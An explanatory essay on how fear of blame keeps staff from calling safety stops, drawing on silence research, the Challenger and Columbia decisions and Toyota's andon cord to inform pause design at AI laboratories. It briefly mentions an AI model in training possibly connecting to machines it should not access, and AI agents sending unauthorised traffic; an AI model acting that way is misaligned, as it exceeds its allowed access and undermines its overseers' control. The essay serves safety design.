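# How fear of blame deters people from calling safety stops, and how AI laboratories could design pauses that staff will use

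## What a safety stop costs the person who calls it

A safety stop is a decision to halt or delay an activity because it may be dangerous, such as a rocket launch, a hospital operation, or the training or release of an AI model. Many organisations let ordinary staff call one. Oil companies and building firms often have a formal rule, called stop-work authority, that any worker may halt a task that seems unsafe. In Toyota's factories, any line worker can call for help with a cord or button known as the andon cord, and the line stops if nobody solves the problem in time. Yet people who hold these powers sometimes let dangerous work continue. One explanation is that they fear what a stop would do to their job, their standing and their friendships. How much that fear explains matters to anyone designing such a power, because the power can't protect people if staff are too afraid to use it.

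Suppose an engineer at an AI laboratory is on call at three in the morning when a monitor flags odd network traffic from a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. The traffic may come from a badly configured logging tool, or from the model connecting to machines it should not access. Halting the run will idle thousands of chips, wake several people and push back a date that the chief executive has already announced. The engineer can halt it alone and has perhaps fifteen minutes to decide, which is too little time to find the cause.

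The engineer could instead write to a manager. This is called escalation, which means passing a concern to someone with more authority to act on it. It shifts the decision and most of the blame for it to the manager, but the run continues in the meantime. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls advanced AI, argues that control requires someone who can interrupt the work, and that the ability to warn, audit, publish or recommend a halt falls short of this. Even a stop may not last, because a manager may override it, which means using higher authority to continue despite a stop or warning.

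Whistleblowing, in the sense of taking a concern outside the organisation, is even less like calling a safety stop, because the engineer has only an ambiguous signal and a quarter of an hour to decide. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% of them knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and at least two-thirds made their first report, inside or outside the organisation, within a year of discovering it.

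Some rules stop work without anyone having to decide to stop it. Under a default to pause, work stops unless someone shows within a set time that the alarm is false. The laboratory in this example has no such rule, so the engineer has to decide whether to call a stop, and everyone will know who made the decision.

### What the caller stands to lose

Anticipated fallout is the harm to job, pay, career, reputation or relationships that a person expects from calling a stop. Retaliation is harm that an employer or colleagues inflict on someone for calling a stop or raising a concern. Retaliation is common in some settings (Beri and Baker found it in 57–67% of their cases), but people can expect fallout even where there is little sign of retaliation.

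In *The Fearless Organization*, Edmondson (2018) describes interviews that she and James Detert conducted with more than 230 employees of a large multinational technology company about times when they had or had not spoken up. A manufacturing technician who had kept quiet about an idea for speeding up production explained, "I have kids in college." When pressed for an example of someone who had lost a job for speaking up, he conceded that everyone knew the company never fired anybody. He had still been afraid enough to keep quiet. Another interviewee said, "To stop or criticize a project would be a career ender".

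Calling a safety stop may carry social costs as well as the risk of dismissal. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with their bosses. Of the 40, 12 mentioned fear of a negative label such as "troublemaker", 11 feared damaging a relationship, 10 thought speaking would make no difference, 9 feared punishment such as losing a job or a promotion, and 8 worried about harming or upsetting someone else. Many gave several reasons. One woman at a consulting firm said her worry had little to do with promotion: "will I become an outcast in the family?" Each reason is only one person ahead of the next, so the study is weak support for the claim, often repeated by writers on the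 subject, that labels and relationships come first. The respondents were also fairly young, all came from part-time MBA classes at one university, and mostly had in mind problems such as an incompetent colleague, a clumsy process or unequal pay. The interviews do establish that employees can fear social costs as well as losing their jobs.

Milliken and colleagues describe how a label gradually harms the person who gets it, though they call this part of their argument speculative. Once people see a colleague as a troublemaker, they take that colleague's next question as more trouble. They share less information and offer less help, so the work gets harder to do well and promotion becomes less likely. For someone on call, the equivalent is a reputation for false alarms. This does further harm, because colleagues who have learned to discount a person's alarms will discount the correct ones too.

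Employees paid partly in shares have more to lose from a stop. Those who leave early may forfeit shares that have not yet vested, and a delayed product may lower the value of shares they already own. Teammates face the same losses, so a stop may also cost the caller's friends money.

All these consequences arise because the disruption from a stop is easier to see than the harm it prevented. If an engineer halts a run, colleagues can see the idle chips, the missed date and the engineer's name in the log by the next morning. They can't see a disaster that the halt prevented. Engineers may find the fault and prove the danger, but often they will change a setting, restart the run and never learn what would have happened without the stop. A correct stop then looks the same as one called when there was no danger.

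Managers, by contrast, cannot see a failure to speak up, even when the silent person sits next to them, as Edmondson points out in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*. In her book she explains that speaking up benefits the organisation or its customers after a delay and with low certainty, while silence benefits the silent person immediately and with high certainty. She sums up the attitude as "no one was ever fired for silence." Taken literally, that is too strong, since people do lose their jobs after disasters, but most silences do not precede a disaster, and nobody investigates those.

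### Two thresholds

A small model makes the imbalance exact. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of stopping, and H the harm that a stop would avert. Stopping costs C for certain and saves H with probability p. The organisation therefore does better to stop when pH > C, or

p > C/H.

The organisation's threshold is the probability of an accident above which halting the run is worth the cost. If, for illustration, halting the run costs $10 million and the accident would cost $1 billion, the threshold is 1%, so the engineer should halt the run on quite weak evidence. Managers may find it hard to accept that when the probability is exactly 1%, 99 of every 100 stops will be mistaken and the policy of calling them will still break even.

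The person deciding whether to call a stop faces other consequences. Let b be the personal harm from a stop that nobody vindicates, m the personal blame for a missed stop (failing to stop when the danger was real), g the credit for a vindicated stop, and v the chance that a correct stop is recognized as correct. Any common unit will do for b, m and g, because only their ratios matter.

Someone who calls a stop earns g if the danger is real and others come to see it, which has probability pv. Otherwise that person pays b. The expected result of stopping is pvg − (1 − pv)b. Someone who lets the work continue pays m if the danger is real, an expected result of −pm. Stopping is the better choice for the person when

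pvg − (1 − pv)b > −pm,

which rearranges to

p > b / (m + v(b + g)).

This is the personal threshold. Suppose the engineer loses b = 2 units for a stop that is never vindicated and m = 3 for a missed one, gains g = 1 for a vindicated stop, and sees only one correct stop in five vindicated (v = 0.2). The threshold is then 2/3.6, or about 56%. At probabilities between 1% and 56%, the organisation wants a stop but the engineer has reason not to call one. At 10%, a stop costs the organisation $10 million and saves it an expected $100 million, but the engineer expects to lose 1.94 units by stopping and only 0.3 by not stopping.

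| What changes | b | m | g | v | Personal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 56% |
| Every correct stop is vindicated | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Heavier blame for a missed stop | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 19% |
| Lighter blame for a missed stop | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | Above 100% |
| Small cost for an unvindicated stop | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 3% |
| Almost no cost for an unvindicated stop | 0.03 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 1% |

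The row with a threshold above 100% describes someone who will not stop the work even when certain of the danger. This does not require extreme values. With the other starting values unchanged, any m below 1.4 is enough, meaning that the blame for a missed stop is less than 70% of the penalty for an unvindicated one, as in a workplace where "no one was ever fired for silence".

The table suggests that punishing missed stops more harshly, the natural response for managers, is an ineffective way to lower the threshold. More than tripling m still leaves it at 19%. Reaching 1% through blame alone, with the other starting values unchanged, would require an m of about 199, roughly a hundred times b. Heavy blame may also backfire in a way the formula omits, because people who will suffer for having known about a danger have a reason not to look into it.

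Cutting b to about 0.03 works far better, because it brings the engineer's threshold into line with the organisation's 1%. Below that value, the engineer will halt the run at probabilities under 1%, where the stop costs more than it saves, and at zero the slightest doubt is enough. Too many stops would waste money, and managers would soon learn to override them. An organisation needs a credible stop, one that staff believe they can use safely, that managers take seriously, and that outsiders expect to be used even when it is costly.

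### What the arithmetic leaves out

The model's biggest omission is conscience. Its engineer cares about blame and credit but not about the people an accident would hurt. Beri and Baker judged that at least 87% of the whistleblowers they studied acted at least partly from moral motives. Their sample contains only people who reported, most of them famous, so it doesn't show how strongly conscience influenced those who kept quiet. But it shows that a theory based only on self-interest would not account for most of the people who come forward.

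The formula can account for conscience with another term beside m, for the moral cost to the engineer of an accident that a stop would have prevented. If that cost is 20 units, the starting threshold of 56% falls to about 8%. But if managers override nine stops in ten, the engineer can expect to prevent only a tenth of such accidents, so the moral term shrinks to 2 and the threshold rises to about 36%. The prospect of an override therefore weakens a decent person's motive to call a stop despite the fallout.

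The model also treats p as a known number, but an engineer facing an ambiguous alarm can only estimate it. Two competent people could look at the same traffic and put the danger at 0.5% and 5%, on opposite sides of the organisation's 1% threshold, and neither could prove the other wrong. Edmondson and Detert's interviews also pointed to an unspoken workplace rule against speaking without solid data. People would routinely have to break that rule to follow a 1% threshold.

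If H includes only the harm to the company, the company will set its threshold for stopping too high from everyone else's point of view. If outsiders bear nine-tenths of the billion-dollar loss, the company's threshold rises from 1% to 10%. An engineer who calculated perfectly on the employer's behalf would still stop too rarely.

Finally, people may stay silent without calculating the consequences at all. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, argue from four studies that employees carry taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate, such as when it might embarrass a boss in front of others. Their survey measures of five such beliefs helped to predict silence beyond what other factors explained. Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, surveyed 696 employees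 in 129 teams and found that members of a team tend to share these beliefs. The shared beliefs helped to explain people's motives for silence even after the researchers controlled for how open the manager seemed. Milliken and colleagues note that frightened people more easily recall things that confirm their fear, which also encourages silence. In the model, b is therefore whatever the engineer believes it to be when deciding whether to call a stop, and a memo promising that nobody will suffer for a stop may not change that belief.

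### Three explanations for a missed stop

People may fail to call a needed safety stop for three reasons: they don't recognise the danger, they expect someone to override the stop or ignore the reason for it, or they fear the repercussions. Better monitoring helps people who do not see the danger, binding authority helps those who expect an override, and protection from repercussions helps those who are afraid. A laboratory that misjudges the reason could spend heavily on protecting staff who had not noticed the danger.

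Failure to recognise danger is easy to underrate, partly because research on employee silence mostly leaves it out. Milliken and colleagues asked people about issues that already concerned them, so someone who had noticed nothing had nothing to report. Such studies can compare fear with futility as reasons for silence, but they cannot show how common either is relative to not noticing a problem. For example, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Less fear of blame would not have helped them much before the audit.

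The evidence is mixed on whether people stay silent more from fear or from a sense of futility. Knoll and colleagues, summarising earlier work, name both vulnerability and futility as the most important reasons for silence. SIOP, the professional society of industrial and organisational psychologists, cites some evidence that apathy is more common than fear, with people keeping quiet because they doubt that anything will change. Morrison's *Employee Voice and Silence* (2022), a review of 158 papers from 2014 to 2021, offers a way to reconcile these findings. How much people speak up depends more on whether they expect to make a difference, while how much they deliberately hold back depends more on whether they feel safe. Speaking up and holding back are separate behaviours, so an employee can make many suggestions and still withhold their most important concern.

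Fear probably deserves more weight for safety stops than it gets in that literature as a whole. Morrison's field covers informal communication up the hierarchy that aims at improvement, and much of it concerns helpful suggestions. Her earlier review, *Employee Voice and Silence* (2014), notes that feeling safe is more closely linked to pointing out problems than to proposing ideas. A stop points out a problem and also immediately disrupts everyone's work. Applying these findings to stops is still an inference, because the studies looked at speaking up and nobody in them had the means to stop the work.

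One experiment helps separate fear from futility as reasons for staying silent. Edmondson describes how she and Detert gave managers from many companies a story in which an employee has an important correction to share with the boss. In one version, the boss's boss is also in the room. Managers were significantly more likely to speak up when the senior person was absent. The risk of embarrassing the boss easily explains this difference, but futility hardly can, because a correction should be more likely to have an effect when someone more powerful hears it. However, the story was hypothetical and its stakes were small.

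Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of them among healthcare workers. They found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key part in why employees stay silent, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*. This finding fits both explanations, because a powerless person is easy to punish and easy to ignore.

The best way to tell why someone didn't call a stop is to ask what would have changed their decision. Someone who didn't recognise the danger would have acted on better information. Someone who thought a stop was futile would have acted if they were sure it would hold, and someone who feared the fallout would have acted if they were sure of keeping their job and standing. Investigators can rarely test this, so they rely on evidence such as a worried email from the day before, repeated earlier warnings that managers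 dismissed, or a colleague who lost their position after the last delay. What people say after an accident is weaker evidence, because "I was afraid" shifts the blame to management and "I had no idea" may be the safest answer to give in front of a lawyer.

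## Engineers and the Challenger and Columbia decisions

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, which killed all seven people aboard, is one of the best-documented missed safety stops. Engineers who had opposed the launch and managers who had approved it testified within weeks, and many of their charts, memos and faxes survive. The Rogers Commission, the official inquiry chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers, published much of this material in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

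### The teleconference of 27 January

The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings at each joint kept hot gas from escaping. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. On the afternoon before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected the temperature in Florida to fall as low as 18°F (−8°C). Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, called together the engineers who knew the joints. They feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal in time. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later compared using cold O-rings to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

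On a first call with Marshall at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol's staff said the launch should wait until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, took this as a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme one level up. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and did not tell Aldrich.

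The main call began at about 8:45. Thiokol's engineers presented 14 charts they had prepared in a hurry. On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had escaped past the first ring and blackened the grease behind it. The engineers expected the rings to be at 27–29°F the next morning. But some evidence weakened their case. Gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, although Boisjoly said much less of it had. Seals had held in tests at 30°F, but Boisjoly objects in *Telecon Meeting* that the test ring sat in a solid metal block that could not flex as the real joint did. NASA staff asked him several times to quantify the danger. He said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get more data since October.

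Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, then recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, asked Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's head of the booster programme, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Mulloy replied that the data were inconclusive and that the second ring should seal if the first did not. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Thiokol's executives had therefore just heard NASA acknowledge that they could, in effect, veto the launch.

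Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the private meeting lasted about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went on arguing. According to Boisjoly, Thompson sketched the joint for the executives and stopped when he saw the look in Mason's eyes. Boisjoly then showed them photographs of the blackened grease and got cold stares. Mason told Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". The four executives made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out reasons for launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

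Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had told Mulloy that he would not sign the recommendation, so Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it. McDonald kept arguing after the call, adding that there was ice on the launch pad and that rough seas were driving back the booster recovery ships. According to the commission's chronology, he was told that this was not his concern. Mulloy later disputed that McDonald had kept protesting, but agreed that McDonald had raised the ice and the weather. Neither Aldrich nor the launch director, Gene Thomas, heard about the argument over the O-rings. Thomas testified that he would not have launched if he had known.

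### The burden of proof

NASA normally expected a contractor to show that its hardware was ready to fly. Under that rule, thin and conflicting data are a reason to wait, and Boisjoly thought that Mulloy's word "inconclusive" should have been enough to stop the launch. Instead, one engineer told Boisjoly, they had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund told the commission, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," and said he had realised only days later that the roles had switched.

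The two rules demand different amounts of evidence. A modest probability of disaster is enough to stop a launch that needs proof of safety, but an organisation that needs proof of danger will in effect stop only when disaster is almost certain, however bad an accident would be. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could not have met that standard even with perfect foresight. Five of the joints held on the flight that killed the crew, so a proof that the cold would make the joints fail would have been wrong about most of them.

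The reversal also made it harder to keep objecting. Boisjoly and Thompson had no new data, so they could only repeat evidence that their superiors had just set aside. Each attempt was less likely to work than the last and made them look more stubborn. Boisjoly says he felt helpless and stopped because further argument was fruitless.

Something similar happened the next morning over the ice. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, could not predict where ice from the pad would go when the engines lit. Its president for space transportation, Rocco Petrone, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought a launch unsafe. At the meeting, one of them said that "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Under the usual rule, that statement was a refusal. Aldrich took it to mean a small extra risk, and the launch went ahead. The commission blamed both sides,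 because Rockwell's recommendation was ambiguous and NASA appeared to be asking a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe. The ice did not cause the accident, but the episode shows how easily managers can miss a polite objection when they are listening for the words "no-go".

### What happened to Boisjoly and McDonald

The record contains little sign that Thiokol punished either man for opposing the launch. Their trouble with the company started when they told the commission about their opposition. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly recalls that company lawyers advised witnesses to answer only yes or no. He, Thompson and McDonald ignored the advice, and Boisjoly handed a commissioner a packet of internal memos. He writes that the president of Thiokol's aerospace operations then secretly ordered staff to keep him away from NASA, while managers assured him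 that he was vital to the redesign of the joint. The same executive rebuked him for making the company's embarrassing problems public. Some colleagues also thought the testimony was hurting the company. Thiokol's leaders told Congress that they had cooperated fully and advised employees to tell the truth.

McDonald went back to a job with almost no duties. "I lost all my engineers and even my secretary," he told The Commercial Dispatch, and he believed that the company wanted him to quit. He described his treatment at a closed hearing on 2 May 1986. Rogers told Kilminster that the treatment was shocking and seemed to be punishment for telling the truth, according to the transcript in the fifth volume of the Rogers Commission's report.

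Edward Markey, a representative from Massachusetts, then introduced a resolution in Congress that threatened to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts. The company relented, promoted McDonald to vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints, according to KPBS (2021). The U.S. Army's *Natick hosts engineer who warned of Space Shuttle Challenger disaster* says that both houses passed the resolution. Boisjoly, writing before 1989, says instead that McDonald got only his old job back, without control of the redesign, while some people who had kept quiet were promoted. McDonald stayed at Thiokol until 2001.

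Boisjoly's career at Thiokol did not recover. The Salt Lake Tribune (2021) reports that the company punished him by placing him on leave, but he said that he could no longer bear the hostility, took time off on an executive's advice and decided not to return. Thiokol put him on extended sick leave in July 1986, and he later lived on disability pay of 60% of his former salary.

Even complete vindication did not protect these engineers. McDonald got his position back because a presidential commission was watching and Congress could threaten the company's business with its largest customer. An engineer who delays a launch that would have gone well does not have that kind of support.

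The two men couldn't rely on their profession's codes of ethics either. In *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*, Boisjoly cites an American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics rule that members must tell an employer or client what harm to expect if their judgment is overruled. He and Thompson had done that before the launch. The National Society of Professional Engineers goes further. If overruling an engineer endangers life or property, its code requires the engineer to notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. That might have meant telephoning Aldrich at midnight. Neither code obliges an employer to keep or promote an engineer who follows it. A strong habit of deference also works against the codes. Ben Powers, a Marshall engineer, told his boss about his worries but went no further because, he explained, "You don't override your chain of command."

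### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that what she calls the normalisation of deviance explains the launch better than fear or misconduct does. When O-rings came back damaged from early flights, engineers and managers studied the damage, found reasons to think it tolerable, and flew again. The damage they had accepted became normal, so somewhat worse damage on a later flight looked like a small step. Nobody raised an alarm because people were following the rules at each stage. On Vaughan's reading, the teleconference followed the same shared rules. Engineers and managers both believed a technical argument needed numbers, and Boisjoly did not have them.

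The commission's records support much of this. In July 1985, after an O-ring failure on a different joint, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, meaning that the problem had to be dealt with before each flight. He then waived it for six consecutive flights. The five Thiokol witnesses at the May hearing, including Boisjoly and McDonald, said that they had never heard of the waivers. The booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it did not trigger the reports that anomalies required. Even the dissenters had found grounds for flying. Boisjoly's chart listed tests that he called his "comfort basis" for continuing under normal conditions. Mulloy testified that McDonald had written to NASA in December 1985 proposing to drop the O-ring problem from its tracking system, a proposal that is much easier to explain by habit than by fear. Mulloy said that he rejected the idea, but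 staff closed the entry by mistake, and the problem did not come up as an open constraint at Challenger's final reviews.

Vaughan's account fits the half-hour caucus less well. Lund and Boisjoly testified that being asked to prove danger was the opposite of what they were used to, so the people in the room were not simply following a familiar rule. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him. He said the caucus had brought out tests in which a ring still sealed with large pieces cut out of it. Those tests had little to do with the main worry, whether a cold ring would move into place at all.

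If the executives were afraid, the clearest reason was the company's standing with NASA. None of the witnesses said that they had feared for their own jobs that night. Boisjoly recognised the danger and said so repeatedly. He stopped because nobody was listening and because he believed that managers had the right to decide. A promise that he would keep his job would have changed nothing, but a vote might have. Lund might well have held his position if someone had asked him to certify that the joint was safe.

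Fear may still have silenced others. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that every engineer in the room opposed the launch, and about ten of them were at the caucus. By Boisjoly's count, only four spoke, two of them for just a few sentences. He thought the rest lacked conviction or courage. He was bitter by then and could not know why they stayed quiet, but a show of hands at that point might have mattered.

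### Columbia and the pictures nobody took

Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam roughly two feet long broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour, according to NASA (2011). Cameras recorded the strike, but the film was too blurry to show any damage. The shuttle broke apart on its return on 1 February, and its seven crew members died.

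During Columbia's flight, engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, a much smaller request than a safety stop. The official investigators' account, published by Spaceflight Now, lists three separate requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. Two of the requests had begun to move through informal contacts with the Defense Department when Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard about them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), she asked colleagues who needed the pictures, found no formal requirement, and had the request cancelled. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers trying to work out how badly the foam had damaged the wing.

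Rodney Rocha, a structural engineer at NASA, represented his division on that team. He had already emailed his managers to ask whether they could "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance". After learning of the refusal, he drafted a much angrier message in which he called the decision "bordering on irresponsible" and reminded readers of the NASA posters that said "If it's not safe, say so". He showed the draft to a colleague but never sent it up the hierarchy. *Email message shows shuttle engineer's concern* (2003) reports that NASA released the text after the accident. Rocha told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that he did not want to jump the chain of command, and that he had raised the need for images and would defer to management. In a later television interview, he said he was too low in the organisation to speak up to Ham.

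These reasons are similar to Boisjoly's and Powers's, but Rocha was more anxious about rank. He does not seem to have expected to be fired, and he was still working at NASA eight years later. He held back because of his sense of what someone in his position could properly do, which resembles the taken-for-granted beliefs about speaking up that Detert and Edmondson measured. He had also learned from the refusals that another request would probably fail.

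More courage would not have fixed everything, because the engineers had only partly recognised the danger. In *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown*, Rocha (2011) shows a short calculation that the team should have done but did not. It puts the force of the impact at thousands of pounds, far more than the panels on the wing's front edge could bear. Without pictures, the team applied its damage models far beyond the tests they were based on and reached the wrong answer. Rocha also regrets that nobody filed a "chit", a formal request that would have forced an official reply. He thinks we will probably never know whether the crew could have been saved.

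Managers had again put the burden of proof on the engineers. They wanted evidence of a serious threat before they would ask for images, but the engineers needed the images to produce that evidence. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised NASA for this and found that managers had created barriers to dissent by announcing their conclusions before the analysis was done. NASA had told the board in early briefings that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board wrote in its chapter on *The Accident's Organizational Causes* that this "did not reflect reality".

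### Technical authority and formal dissent

The board recommended that NASA take control of technical requirements, including the power to waive them, away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. NASA responded with a system it calls technical authority, in which senior engineers and safety officials must approve departures from technical requirements. These officials are outside the project's chain of command and have separate funding. A project manager could no longer impose a constraint and then waive it alone, as Mulloy did six times. NASA also set up an engineering and safety centre to test and analyse problems independently.

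NASA's formal dissent process addresses the difficulty Rocha described. Someone who thinks a decision is wrong can record a dissent, which goes to the next level of management and can be appealed as far as the agency's head. The appeal follows the chain of command, so an engineer does not have to jump the chain to use it. The process also makes it harder for someone like Reinartz to keep a disagreement from the people above. But it escalates the disagreement without pausing work by default, since managers can let work continue at their own risk during the appeal. A dissenter also has to sign an objection to a decision made by people they will continue to work with.

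Rocha lists several other routes, including anonymous forms at mission meetings, an ombudsman and direct emails to senior managers. In 2011 he was already worried that these routes were weakening. He warned that managers listened to everything just after an accident, but that their attention faded with time and they no longer invited dissent as strongly. A written right to object does little to help people who can see that their manager doesn't want to hear objections.

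In 2024 NASA faced a decision much like Challenger's, but this time it rightly required proof that the flight would be safe, rather than proof that it would be unsafe. Thrusters had failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed test. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring them home safely. NASA's experts could not agree that it would, and in August the agency decided to send Starliner back empty and return the astronauts on a SpaceX craft months later. Managers acted on the experts' doubts, but that does not show how safe the experts felt raising them. The empty capsule landed without serious trouble in September, so anyone who had pressed for caution could not point to a disaster as justification.

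## Toyota's line-stop cord and speaking up in hospitals

Workers on a Toyota assembly line raise alarms as a normal part of a shift, whereas the engineers who objected before the Challenger and Columbia accidents had to do something rare and conspicuous in front of people who outranked them. Hospitals have copied Toyota's system, and medical researchers have run experiments in which a senior doctor deliberately makes a mistake to see which juniors object.

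### How the andon cord works

Each worker on the line does the same job on every car and usually has about a minute to do it. A worker who finds a faulty part or falls behind pulls the cord. According to Gemba Academy, a company that teaches Toyota's methods, the pull lights up the station's number on a board and plays a tune, and the team leader comes over to help. The line keeps moving in the meantime. Jeffrey Liker and David Meier, who wrote a handbook on Toyota, put the gap between a pull and a stop at perhaps 5 to 30 seconds, according to Lean Blog (2026), a site about Toyota-style management. If the leader solves the problem in that time, the line doesn't stop. Otherwise it stops when the car reaches a fixed position at the end of the work cycle.

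Toyota explained the delay in a 1992 booklet, described in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026). Letting the line run on gives the supervisor time to fix the problem. It also means that all the stations are at the same point in their work if the line does halt.

The team leader who answers a cord pull ranks only slightly above the worker who made it. *Teams at NUMMI* (Adler, 1996) describes field research at a California car plant that Toyota ran as a joint venture with General Motors. Each team leader looked after five to seven workers, belonged to the same union and earned 60 cents an hour more. Leaders were supposed to spend only about 40% of their time working on the line, which left them free to help. By custom, a leader thanks the worker for pulling the cord, even when the problem is trivial. Between calls, the leader should investigate what caused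 the earlier ones, according to former Toyota manager Takehiko Harada's account in Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026).

This arrangement brings the worker's personal threshold close to the company's. Most pulls do not stop the line, so the company loses little from each one. The worker risks little too, because colleagues see pulls all day and forget them. The leader looks at the car within seconds, so a worker who was right almost always gets the credit. For the engineer in the earlier example, cutting the penalty from 2 units to 0.1 and recognising every correct stop would lower the personal threshold from 56% to about 2%.

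Workers also only have to ask for help. The line stops by itself if the help isn't enough, so they don't have to decide whether the problem is worth stopping it for. This is close to pausing by default.

Actual stops are still expensive because Toyota keeps almost no spare parts between one stage and the next, so a halt in one place soon spreads. Adler found that even in one of the best-regarded car plants in America, managers one level above the team leaders sometimes overrode a cord pull when they were under pressure to produce. They pulled the cord again at once to keep the line going and left the underlying problem for later.

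### What a quiet cord means

In 2008 the BBC reported that workers pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and about twice a week at the truck factory Ford had recently opened in Dearborn, Michigan. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) repeats these figures, as management writers often do, but they are rough. Gemba Academy, citing Toyota's own virtual tour of the Kentucky plant, gives 5,000 pulls a day for 2,000 vehicles, which is about twelve times the BBC's figure over a five-day week. The two sources may have counted different kinds of call. By either count, Toyota's workers pulled the cord far more often than Ford's.

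Liker told Lean Blog (2007) that Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before the plant opened, and had trained team leaders to stand by and answer calls. Workers still pulled the cord only twice a week. The news report blamed "generations of mistrust between shop-floor workers and managers". That is plausible, but the number of pulls cannot show what the workers were thinking.

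The joint-venture plant shows that mistrust can be overcome. The venture reopened a General Motors factory where unexcused absence had often run above 20% and where a union official described labour relations as "war". More than 95% of the first assembly workers came from the old factory. By 1986 the workforce was almost twice as productive as the old factory's had been in its best years. Adler reports that workers appreciated the cord because it showed that managers would sacrifice production for quality. But Toyota had also changed the union's role, the training and the work schedules, so not much of the improvement can be attributed to the cord alone. Workers may also have pulled the cord because they had little time to fix a problem alone. Under Toyota, they were busy for about 57 seconds of every minute, compared with 45 or fewer before.

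Taiichi Ohno, the engineer behind Toyota's production system, said that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad. This is why Toyota's managers treat a fall in cord pulls as a possible warning. To find out whether problems have become rarer or workers have stopped reporting them, managers can compare the number of pulls with the faults that inspectors catch later. If pulls fall and those faults do not, workers are letting problems through.

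Workers pull the andon cord for problems that are easier to confirm than those behind most safety stops. A team leader can usually see a badly fitted door at a glance, whereas nobody could have confirmed in 30 seconds that a cold O-ring would fail. Hospitals deal with both kinds of problem.

### Virginia Mason's patient safety alerts

In the early 2000s Gary Kaplan, chief executive of the Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle, decided that hospital staff should be able to stop the line as Toyota's workers did. Colleagues worried that constant alarms would paralyse the hospital. "The fear was that we would never get the line started again," recalls Cathie Furman, one of the hospital's executives, in Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*. Kaplan insisted, and he asked executives to promise to drop whatever they were doing and respond to alarms in person, to show that the hospital was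 serious.

Any employee who sees that a patient has been harmed, or might be, can call a patient safety alert by phone or online. *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009) describes a duty to report a dangerous situation immediately, and the report then prompts an investigation. Such a duty probably makes it easier to call an alert on a colleague, because a nurse can tell an annoyed surgeon that the rules required it, and staff have to justify staying quiet rather than speaking up.

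Staff called the 50,000th alert in September 2014, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. By the end of that year they were calling an average of 879 a month, a record, and managers were aiming for 1,000. The system had been running for about twelve years, so the long-run average was roughly 350 a month. By setting a target for more alerts, managers show staff that they welcome them, though they could also encourage trivial ones.

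Many of the alerts in these figures report harm that has already happened, which makes them closer to accident reports than to safety stops. Executives could also hardly have dropped everything for almost 30 alerts a day, so by 2014 most callers must have got a more modest response than Kaplan first promised.

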